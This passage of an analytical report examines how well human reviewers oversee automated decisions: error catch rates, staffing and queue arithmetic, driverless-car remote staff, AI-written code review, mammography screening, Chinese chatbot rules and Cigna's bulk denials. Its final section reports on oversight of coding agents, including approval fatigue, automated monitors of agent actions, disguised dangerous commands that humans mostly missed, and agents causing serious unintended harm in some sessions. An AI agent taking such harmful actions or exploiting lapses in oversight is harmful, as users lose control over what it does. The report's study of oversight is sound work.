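| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. It is unclear whether they kept that gain afterwards, but they did not fall below where they had started. Individual results varied a lot. One experienced doctor's result fell from 36 to 28 percent between the first and last phases, and another's rose from 14 to 28 percent. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

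The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones no longer had it at all, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. In that case, the doctors had got used to waiting for the machine to mark polyps, rather than forgotten how to find them. An earlier experiment that both Pedersen and Zhou cite fits this explanation, because people's eyes moved around the screen less when the detection tool was on.

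The Polish situation is more relevant to reviewers, because they work with the system every day and must notice when it misses something. When it does, a temporary habit of waiting for the machine does as much damage as a permanent loss of skill. But the evidence is limited and comes from one medical procedure, and loan officers may respond differently.

The possible loss must also be weighed against what the tool finds. Across 44 randomised trials summarised by Zhou, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when using AI and 36.7 percent without it. But if working with AI makes the same doctors worse on days without it, some of that gap could come from their weaker performance in the comparison group. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but it is difficult to confirm without knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

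### What raises the catch rate

The simplest proposal is to have reviewers form their own opinion before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 online participants, who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some made a choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait. Together, these designs reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so offices may find it hard to keep using them.

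This is decent evidence that the method can work, but the task was easy and the participants weren't professionals. Budzyń and colleagues say researchers should still test such techniques in medicine. Judging first also has a drawback if the reviewer is much weaker than the system. On Microsoft's difficult cases, a doctor who decided first would have disagreed with the machine most of the time, and would usually have been wrong. It is then better to treat a disagreement as a reason for a second look, perhaps by a colleague, than as a reason to override the machine.

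**Planted errors.** Airports insert fake images of weapons into the scans that screeners see. An employer could do the same with fake applications, as long as it removed them before anybody acted on them. Planting errors makes mistakes less rare, which should help because Wolfe and his colleagues found that people miss rare targets more often. In 2007 they showed that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people miss fewer rare ones afterwards. That was again a laboratory search task, and the result may not carry over to work such as spotting a garbled transcript.

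Planted errors are perhaps more valuable for measuring the catch rate. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, an employer would have to re-examine about 5,000 to find 100 real mistakes, but it can plant 100 in an afternoon. It needs to plant a fair number to get a precise estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. The result holds only for the kinds of mistake the employer plants, and it doesn't measure false overrides.

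Nearly every law requires trained reviewers, yet the evidence for general training is weak. The Pakistani doctors were still vulnerable to bad advice after twenty hours of it. In the Washington experiment, some participants took an unconscious bias test, like those used in workplace training, before they looked at the CVs. Their willingness to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes rose by up to 13 percent, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant, so the result is only suggestive. Training on the known faults of one particular system, with feedback, seems more promising. The European professionals asked for roughly that, and for information on how their past decisions had turned out.

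**Better displays.** Showing reviewers an explanation of the output has a mixed record. The professionals in the European study could see how the software had graded every characteristic, and it still made them more likely to discriminate. Spatola, drawing on an analysis from Stanford, writes that explanations reduce excessive reliance only if checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the task and the reviewer has a reason to check. A list of weights for six characteristics fails the first condition, because the reviewer can't tell from it whether the applicant is any good. A link that plays the ten seconds of audio behind a low score would probably meet it.

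In a study by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists also reviewed a language model's work, checking exam grades given by OpenAI's o4-mini with the help of printed answers and a sample solution. The participants then sketched displays they would have liked, which the researchers turned into twelve design considerations. Nobody has yet shown that people with such a display catch more wrong grades. The experiments on rare targets give better support for a button that lets reviewers undo their last decision, since they can use it to correct mistakes they notice just after deciding.

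### From the laboratory to trained staff

In laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answer, or at least decide what the software will recommend. By randomly assigning people to different conditions, they can show that bad advice *causes* worse decisions. A company's records can rarely show this, and the audit of Michigan's fraud findings could not.

Catch rates from experiments don't transfer well to the workplace, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low. Experiments include many errors because researchers would otherwise need thousands of cases. In one arm of the Pakistani trial, half of the cases contained a planted mistake. Reviewers who meet one mistake in fifty will probably catch a smaller share. But unlike the people in most experiments, trained staff know their field, can ask colleagues, may see the consequences of a bad decision, and can take longer than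 four minutes if their employer lets them.

Experience seems to help reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but even the most experienced can miss many of them. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists a set of mammograms with classifications they said came from an AI. When the suggested category was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. The radiologists knew they were in a study, which might have made them more careful than usual, or less careful because no patient was waiting for the result.

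None of these experiments followed recruiters or loan officers for months as they handled their own cases, with mistakes as rare as they normally are. An employer can partly fill that gap by planting errors to estimate the catch rate and having a second person re-examine a sample of overrides without knowing what the software or the first reviewer decided. To find wrong rejections, it could interview a small random sample of rejected applicants and see how many it would like to hire.

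## How many people does review take?

A reviewer with 12 minutes for a loan file can compare the payslip with the application and read the applicant's explanation. A reviewer with 20 seconds can look at the score and click. How much time each file gets depends on how many reviewers the deployer employs, and the calculation fits on one line:

reviewers = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per day

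Suppose a large lender refuses 5,000 applications a day. Its reviewers work eight-hour days, but breaks, meetings and training leave 70 percent of that time, or 336 minutes, for files. The table shows how many reviewers the lender needs at work each day, rounded up.

| What the reviewers do | Reviews per day | Minutes each | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every refusal in full | 5,000 | 12 | 179 |
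| Check every refusal briefly | 5,000 | 1 | 15 |
| Glance at every refusal | 5,000 | ⅓ | 5 |
| Check the riskiest tenth in full | 500 | 12 | 18 |
| Review only for the 4 percent who ask | 200 | 45 | 27 |

In each of the first three rows, the lender can truthfully say that a person reviews every refusal, but review in the first row costs 36 times as much as in the third. If a rule requires review but doesn't specify how long it should take, the lender therefore gets to decide the biggest cost.

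A small increase in the time per case also raises the number of reviewers needed. If reviewers spend two more minutes writing down their reasons, a full check takes 14 minutes and the lender needs 209 reviewers instead of 179. An employer or lender in Colorado would be wise to require these written reasons.

An inspector can also use the formula in reverse. A lender with 15 reviewers and 5,000 refusals a day can't be giving each refusal more than about a minute on average, regardless of what its training manual requires. The inspector needs only these two figures and doesn't have to open a file. The calculation can show that a full review of every case is impossible, but it doesn't prove that the review is good.

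Review on request is harder to plan because the lender doesn't know how many people will ask. If 8 percent ask instead of 4, it needs 54 reviewers. The work doesn't equal that of a 12-minute check of every refusal until about 27 percent ask. The lender also partly controls this share, since fewer people will ask if the notice is confusing or the form is hard to find. A regulator that sees very few requests should check that the notice is clear before concluding that applicants are satisfied.

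All of these figures are for people at work on a given day. If the lender operates 260 days a year and each reviewer works 220 of those days, it has to employ 212 people to have 179 at work each day.

### Two reviewers, day and night

A two-person rule doubles the work if both people do a full check. The lender would need 358 reviewers, and more if somebody had to settle disagreements. Having the second person check only a sample, or only the riskiest cases, would add much less work, but a rule like the AI Act's for biometric matches doesn't allow that.

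When there are few decisions to review, staffing depends more on the hours of cover than on the number of cases. Aurora (2026), a company that runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its remote staff work 12-hour day or night shifts, four days one week and three the next. That averages 42 hours a week, so keeping one seat occupied for all 168 hours of the week takes four people, before allowing for illness or holidays.

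A security firm that must have two people confirm each biometric match would need at least eight people on this rota, even if its system produced only one match a night. Breaks require further cover. Aurora tells its staff to leave the workstation during breaks, which is sensible for people who have to stay alert for 12 hours, but a workstation with only one person on shift is then unattended at lunch.

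Small deployers can reduce this cost by sharing reviewers. The AI Act lets the two people come from different organisations, so several firms could jointly pay for one night desk. The desk would still need reviewers who understand each firm's system.

### Approvals that can't wait

The headcount formula assumes that the work can wait until somebody is free. Requests from the 200 applicants who ask the lender to look again can wait, because Colorado allows 45 days. The assumption fails when a customer is at a shop counter or an AI agent has stopped until a person approves its next step. For these live approvals, the deployer also has to know how long requests wait.

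Suppose one reviewer clears an average of 10 requests an hour. The average time from a request's arrival to its clearance, in hours, is

1 ÷ (requests cleared per hour − requests arriving per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

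At 10 arrivals an hour or more, the queue never settles and keeps growing.

Requests take half an hour because they arrive unevenly, even though each needs about six minutes of work and the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time. Five may come in ten minutes and then none for half an hour. The five have to wait their turn, and the reviewer can't use the quiet half hour to work ahead. The busier the reviewer is on average, the fewer quiet periods there are to clear a backlog. At 8 arrivals an hour, an average of 4 requests are waiting or under review, and at 9.5 the average is 19.

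The reviewer's idle time, a fifth of the total, keeps waits short, though a manager could easily see it as waste. Raising the load from 8 to 9.5 requests an hour gets 19 percent more work out of the same reviewer, but waits become four times as long.

This is the simplest model of a queue, and real approval desks differ from it. It assumes that one reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive and that no one gives up waiting. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average time from request to decision at 9.5 arrivals an hour would fall from two hours to about 63 minutes. If requests came in bursts, for example because every programmer started their agents at nine in the morning, the average would be longer.

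Sharing a queue shortens the average time considerably. If two reviewers handle 19 requests an hour from a common queue, the average is about 62 minutes, although each is as busy as the lone reviewer with 9.5. When one reviewer has a difficult case, the other can keep working through the queue. Splitting reviewers into small specialist teams loses some of this advantage but may still be worth it if specialists catch more mistakes.

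AI agents are a partial exception, because an agent waiting for approval usually stops and makes no further requests. This keeps the queue from growing forever, but the agents sit idle, and the deployer loses much of the speed it wanted from them.

### One remote worker for 43 cars

Operators of driverless cars have the most experience of sharing a few people among many machines. Waymo's *Advice, Not Control* (2026) reported that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote-assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 cars. On Aurora's rota, keeping 70 people on duty would take at least 280 employees.

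Waymo's cars were giving over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride on average, including time spent waiting for requests from the cars. That is too little time for staff to watch every ride from start to finish.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to a post quoted by the website Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. At the earlier ratio, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty.

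Waymo can manage with so few staff because they mostly don't have to approve what its cars do. A car sends a request for advice when it encounters something confusing, such as an unusual road closure, but the software still does the driving. May Mobility, which also answered the senator, has something closer to an approval prompt. If a vehicle's planned move falls outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, remote staff can approve it or suggest another.

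Staffing depends just as much on what happens when nobody answers. Aurora's trucks are supposed to stay safe without a reply, for instance by pulling off the freeway. A delay then holds up the truck and perhaps blocks a lane, but it shouldn't cause a crash. A deployer can employ enough people for a normal hour if its system can stop safely while it waits, but needs enough for an unusually busy one if waiting is dangerous.

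A ratio of cars to staff means little without a figure for how often the cars request help. If each request took two minutes and all the cars were in service, one person could handle 43 cars only if each requested help less than once every 86 minutes on average. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. A hospital or bank that wants to copy the ratio therefore doesn't know the most important number behind it.

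The senator's report also found that half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Hiring abroad makes a large team easier to afford, but the reviewers may not know the rules they are applying. According to federal investigators, a Waymo car once relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The report doesn't establish where that worker was, so the case isn't evidence against overseas staff in particular, but it does weaken the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

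### Three times the code, one and a half times the reviewers

Waymo planned for few interventions, but many companies give AI to the people who produce the work before thinking about the people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that did this. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured in merged *pull requests* (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

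The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. By then about nine in ten pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, and the median change had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The table shows how review changed.

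| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate how much reviewing people still did, because the number of pull requests grew so much. The number that a human reviewed rose about 2.4 times, and the number that got a written comment rose by about two thirds. Reviews with comments hardly changed per reviewer, staying at around three a month for the median reviewer, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Most of the additional pull requests got an approval without a comment, a machine's review or both. The number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

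An experienced programmer may read a good change closely and approve it without comment. But when people have twice as many changes to review in the same working week, most of them longer, they probably read each one less closely.

The available quality measures didn't get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that less human review didn't cause a sudden collapse in quality. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little, or the automated reviewers made up for the loss. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages, code that will be hard to maintain, and defects nobody has fixed yet. The company also had generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may find the change harder.

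Lenders should be careful about relying on this result. When a bad code change causes trouble, the trouble is usually visible and a programmer can undo the change, but a wrongly refused applicant goes away without causing any error in the lender's records.

The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person had formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors probably account for it. The rate for "fleet operators" fell below 30 percent, but it was only about 50 percent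 in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain why their rate is lower.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity along with output, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. The software company would have needed 3.1 times as many reviewers to keep the load per reviewer at its old level, which would have used up much of the time that AI saved.

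### A trial that cut human reading by 44 percent

Reducing review did no measurable harm in breast cancer screening, where researchers tested the change properly before anyone adopted it widely. In standard double reading, two radiologists look at every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI (Mammography Screening with AI) trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need a second radiologist.

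*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the final results of a trial in Sweden's national screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 to two groups of about 53,000, and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. One group got standard double reading without AI. In the other, software scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

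An earlier analysis found that this use of AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. If the saving held for the whole trial, they did about 59,000 readings in the AI group, instead of the 106,000 that double reading would have required. Another analysis found that screening with AI detected 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might have grown too slowly to cause harm, so finding more doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. The main measure in the final results was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards.

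| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the share correctly cleared comes from a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Screening also caught 73.8 percent of cancers with double reading and a significantly larger share in the AI group. AusDoc reports that the AI group had 27 percent fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21 percent fewer large tumours.

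News reports emphasised that interval cancers fell by 12 percent, but that is about 82 women against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did. That is enough for staffing, because a hospital can do the same job with 44 percent less reading. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that the researchers see the shortage of health workers as a reason to consider the method.

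The same cut would reduce the number of reviewers the lender needs under a two-person rule from 358 to 200. But in the MASAI trial, a radiologist still looked at every woman's images, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist did too. The trial is therefore not evidence for letting software clear or refuse people on its own.

The trial also had a way to find out later what reviewers had missed, which most deployers lack. A missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, and Swedish doctors record it. A lender has no such record for the people it refused, so it should pay for careful second checks or a lending experiment before it reduces review.

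### The takeover duty China dropped

A safety rule can also fail because nobody can staff it. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for *companion chatbots*, which imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Article 11 required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm. The provider also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and its safety assessments had to cover how it handled these takeovers.

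Carnegie Endowment (2026) called this requirement "striking and logistically complicated" and found the instinct behind it understandable. Staff have to review cases as they arrive, because nobody in the queue can be asked to wait.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a service has 10 million users a day, one in 100,000 of them triggers a takeover, and each takeover lasts 40 minutes. That makes 100 takeovers a day, or 4,000 minutes of work. If the conversations could wait, 12 people with 336 productive minutes each could handle a day's takeovers, and the service would employ about 17 people to cover weekends as well.

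But they can't wait. About three takeovers would be in progress at once on average, and sometimes many more. If takeovers arrived at random and equally often by day and night, about one user in 180 would find nobody free with eight people on duty. Keeping eight on duty takes 32 employees on Aurora's rota, before cover for breaks and absence, and most of them would be idle much of the time. They would also need training for conversations in which a mistake could be fatal.

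False alarms could easily multiply these numbers. Users write fiction, quote songs and exaggerate, which can look like an emergency, and a cautious provider would rather send a person too often than miss a real one. If four harmless conversations triggered a takeover for every real emergency, the service would have 500 takeovers a day.

The final rules, issued by five agencies in April 2026 and in force since 15 July, no longer require a person to take over. Under Article 13, a provider that discovers an obvious threat to a user's life must take the measures needed to intervene, such as offering help, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty now covers users who face or have suffered a serious financial loss. Since the rules don't require a person to do any of this, a provider might try to meet most of the duty with automatic messages.

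Article 9 of the final rules requires providers to have technical measures and staff for content management that suit the type and scale of the service and the characteristics of its users. A service with many elderly or teenage users would presumably need more staff than one of the same size for other adults. But the article sets no staffing ratio, response time or minimum number of people on duty at night. The draft had a similar clause, so the takeover duty was the part that would have made providers employ people for emergencies.

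aisafetychina (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, explains the change as the removal of requirements that would have been hard for industry to implement at scale. The same revision made the protection of children stricter, with a complete ban on virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. A provider can enforce a ban like that largely with software.

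The highest fine is far less than the wages of 32 people. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts it at 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and does harm. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much more serious threat to a large company.

Some providers have withdrawn services voluntarily. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026), China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-made personas around the day the rules took effect. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March. The rules contain many other duties, so staffing may have had little to do with the shutdowns, and smaller companion apps kept running. Still, a legislator who requires a person for every emergency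 should expect some providers to withdraw the service, and whether that protects users depends on what they use instead.

Dropping the takeover duty was defensible if providers couldn't have met it, because a takeover an hour late helps nobody. But the rules could instead have set a maximum response time for only the largest services, or let providers share a crisis desk, as small firms might share night reviewers.

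### Where reviewers come from

Even if the lender can pay for 179 reviewers, it may not find them. People who can tell when a loan was wrongly refused have usually spent years deciding on loans, and software now makes many of those decisions. In a Business Today column, a partner at the consultancy KPMG in India writes that credit analysts and claims specialists learned judgement from junior work, which is often the first work a company automates. The column is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the shortage.

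Suppose the lender's reviewers stay in the job for six years on average, and each first needs three years as a loan officer. To keep 179 reviewers, the lender has to replace about 30 a year, so it needs about 90 people in training at any time. Before automation, those trainees did necessary work by deciding on applications. Now the software decides, so the lender has to either pay 90 people to learn by doing work it no longer needs from them or hire from competitors that have the same problem. If it reviews only on request, with 27 reviewers, it needs about 14 trainees.

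The shortage wouldn't appear at first, because a company that automates junior work still employs the people who used to do or supervise it, and they are the obvious first reviewers. Aurora has retrained former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistants. Business Today's columnist recommends the same for professionals whose jobs AI is changing. This works well for one generation, but when the former drivers retire, fewer people with years of experience on the road will be available to replace them.

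Software companies may notice the problem sooner. He and colleagues cite research finding that the ability to check and debug AI-written code remains concentrated among experienced developers. Other work they cite suggests that AI's extra output leaves more maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. Reviewers may also lose skill while working with AI, as the colonoscopy studies suggest, so a company can't assume that the experienced reviewers it hires will stay skilled.

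The columnist proposes that companies rebuild the apprenticeship. Trainees would rotate through hands-on work, review cases alongside the AI and practise on files with planted errors. The lender could let trainees decide 200 applications a day without seeing the software's answers, and have a senior reviewer compare their decisions with the software's before any go out. At 12 minutes each, that is a day's work for about seven trainees, so 90 trainees would each get only a little practice. A mixture of live cases and old loans with known outcomes would be cheaper.

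Few people want to be reviewers for long, because the job seems to lead nowhere. The column suggests credentials and a path from review into risk management or product design. That would make recruitment easier but shorten the six years that reviewers stay. If the lender's reviewers moved on after three years, the lender would need 60 new ones a year and about 180 people in training, roughly one for every reviewer. Paying reviewers more to stay might be cheaper than training that many.

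No lender has much reason to train more people than it needs, since a competitor can hire them away. A shared qualification paid for by the whole industry would reduce this problem. Colorado's rule, which requires only commercially reasonable review, could make it worse, because if every lender stops training loan officers, each can more easily show that there is nobody to hire.

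## What happens to review under daily pressure?

A deployer can start with enough trained reviewers and still have careless review a year later, when files have piled up and the system has usually been right. Laboratory experiments rarely last long enough to show this decline, but records from three kinds of workplace give some idea of it. Health insurers were legally required to review, users of AI agents could mostly choose whether to review, and Amazon tightened its code review after a series of outages.

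### Health insurance: 1.2 seconds per denial

In many US states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal records to show how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this duty.

Cigna had a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list. According to former employees, the company's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

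At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes per file, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 70 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. It also said that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment, though they can still leave the patient with the bill. One patient, himself a doctor, was charged $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and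 an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Before PXDX, Cigna often paid small claims because an ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PXDX list. It estimated that this would let it deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, probably less than an ordinary review would have cost, so the denials would save money only because the doctors would spend almost no time on them.

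Cigna also tracked its doctors' speed. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PXDX cases they had cleared, and one director denied about 121,000 claims in two months. The pressure extended beyond bulk denials. Debby Day spent nearly 15 years at Cigna reviewing cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. According to an account carried by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, the company told her to work faster or risk dismissal. She said the files she received increasingly contained errors that could lead to wrongful denials. A doctor who corrects such errors takes longer and so scores worse on a measure of speed alone.

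Patients could appeal a PXDX denial, and if nobody had opened their file beforehand, the appeal was the first real review. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. ProPublica reported later in 2023 on appeals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans mainly for people over 65. Members appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80 percent of all denials were wrong.

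### What changed for insurers after 2023

A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. According to The Hospitalist, two Cigna plan members also sued the company in California, alleging that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead.

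Several states have since set more precise duties. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Texas has barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part, since September 2025. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement.

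PXDX already seemed hard to reconcile with California's older rule. Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that spending a few seconds on each case would hardly comply. Cigna's lawyers had nevertheless approved the idea, according to a former official who helped conceive it. SB 1120 makes such an approval harder to justify, because a doctor who never opens a file can't have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time per case and no maximum caseload. An insurer could show its doctors a software-written summary of the history, give them thirty seconds, and argue that they had considered it.

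A law that requires a person to make the decision also doesn't stop an employer from pressing that person to agree with the software. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length its software predicted. UnitedHealth says the software is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. But under a target like that, staff who often disagree with the prediction fail at their job.

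It is unclear whether doctors now spend longer on denials. Insurers don't routinely publish review times, and Cigna's became public only because reporters saw internal records. A state regulator could find out for the insurers it oversees by asking them for similar records.

### AI agents: approving less, interrupting more

Most programmers can turn off their coding agent's approval prompts, so their behaviour shows what happens to review when it is optional. Claude Code users approved 93 percent of its prompts, according to an Anthropic figure from early 2026 cited by the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention.

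That may well happen, but the 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, ten of the actions are dangerous, and two users each approve 93 percent of the requests. One user could refuse all ten dangerous actions and 60 harmless ones that wouldn't have helped, while the other refuses 70 harmless actions and approves all ten dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's habits change with experience, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until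 it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. New users approve each step (a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms), so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong (a "switch").

This reading is plausible, but the interruption rate could rise without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose people interrupt in 2 percent of turns when they approve each step, and in 17 percent when they have turned approval off, because interrupting is then their only way to stop the agent. If the share of turns without approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 8 percent. That is most of the increase Anthropic found, even though users in each mode behave as before.

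In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary teamwork rather than someone catching a dangerous action. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input.

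The people with 750 sessions may also have differed from the start. Somebody who disliked handing over control might have stopped using the agent after 30 sessions, and so wouldn't be among the experienced users.

None of these figures counts the mistakes that users missed. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test by Anthropic in which people caught disguised dangerous commands 13.6 percent of the time, while an automated check caught them 89 percent of the time. People might do better with ordinary mistakes, which nobody has disguised. Still, the test is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the testers knew which commands users should have refused.

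Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3 percent of real-use sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. People who approve by hand may be doing riskier work, which could explain some of the gap. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so many new users will never form the habit of approving each step.

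#### Figures from OpenAI and Cursor

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within its sandbox, where it needs no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Answering those prompts would take two hours at ten seconds each, or 12 hours at a minute each. When a second AI model reviewed the 720 instead, it rejected seven, and three of those ended with a question to the user.

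If the model was right about those seven, a person would have had to spot roughly one bad request in a hundred, and people miss more of what they rarely see. The prompts also led some users to weaken the sandbox. A sizable minority had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Since a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, these users had given up most of their protection, perhaps without realising it.

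Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also replaced many of its prompts with a reviewing model. Its developers Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they give no measurement of this. About 7 percent of chats in the new mode interrupt the user at least once.

All three companies sell agents, and their customers want fewer interruptions. This is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's advice that governments should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic argues that such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that people's ability to monitor the agent and intervene matters more. The evidence on coding agents mostly supports this.

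Decisions about people are harder to supervise than software. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because programmers can test and compare results before release. An employer has no such test for rejecting a job applicant.

### Amazon: more review after the outages

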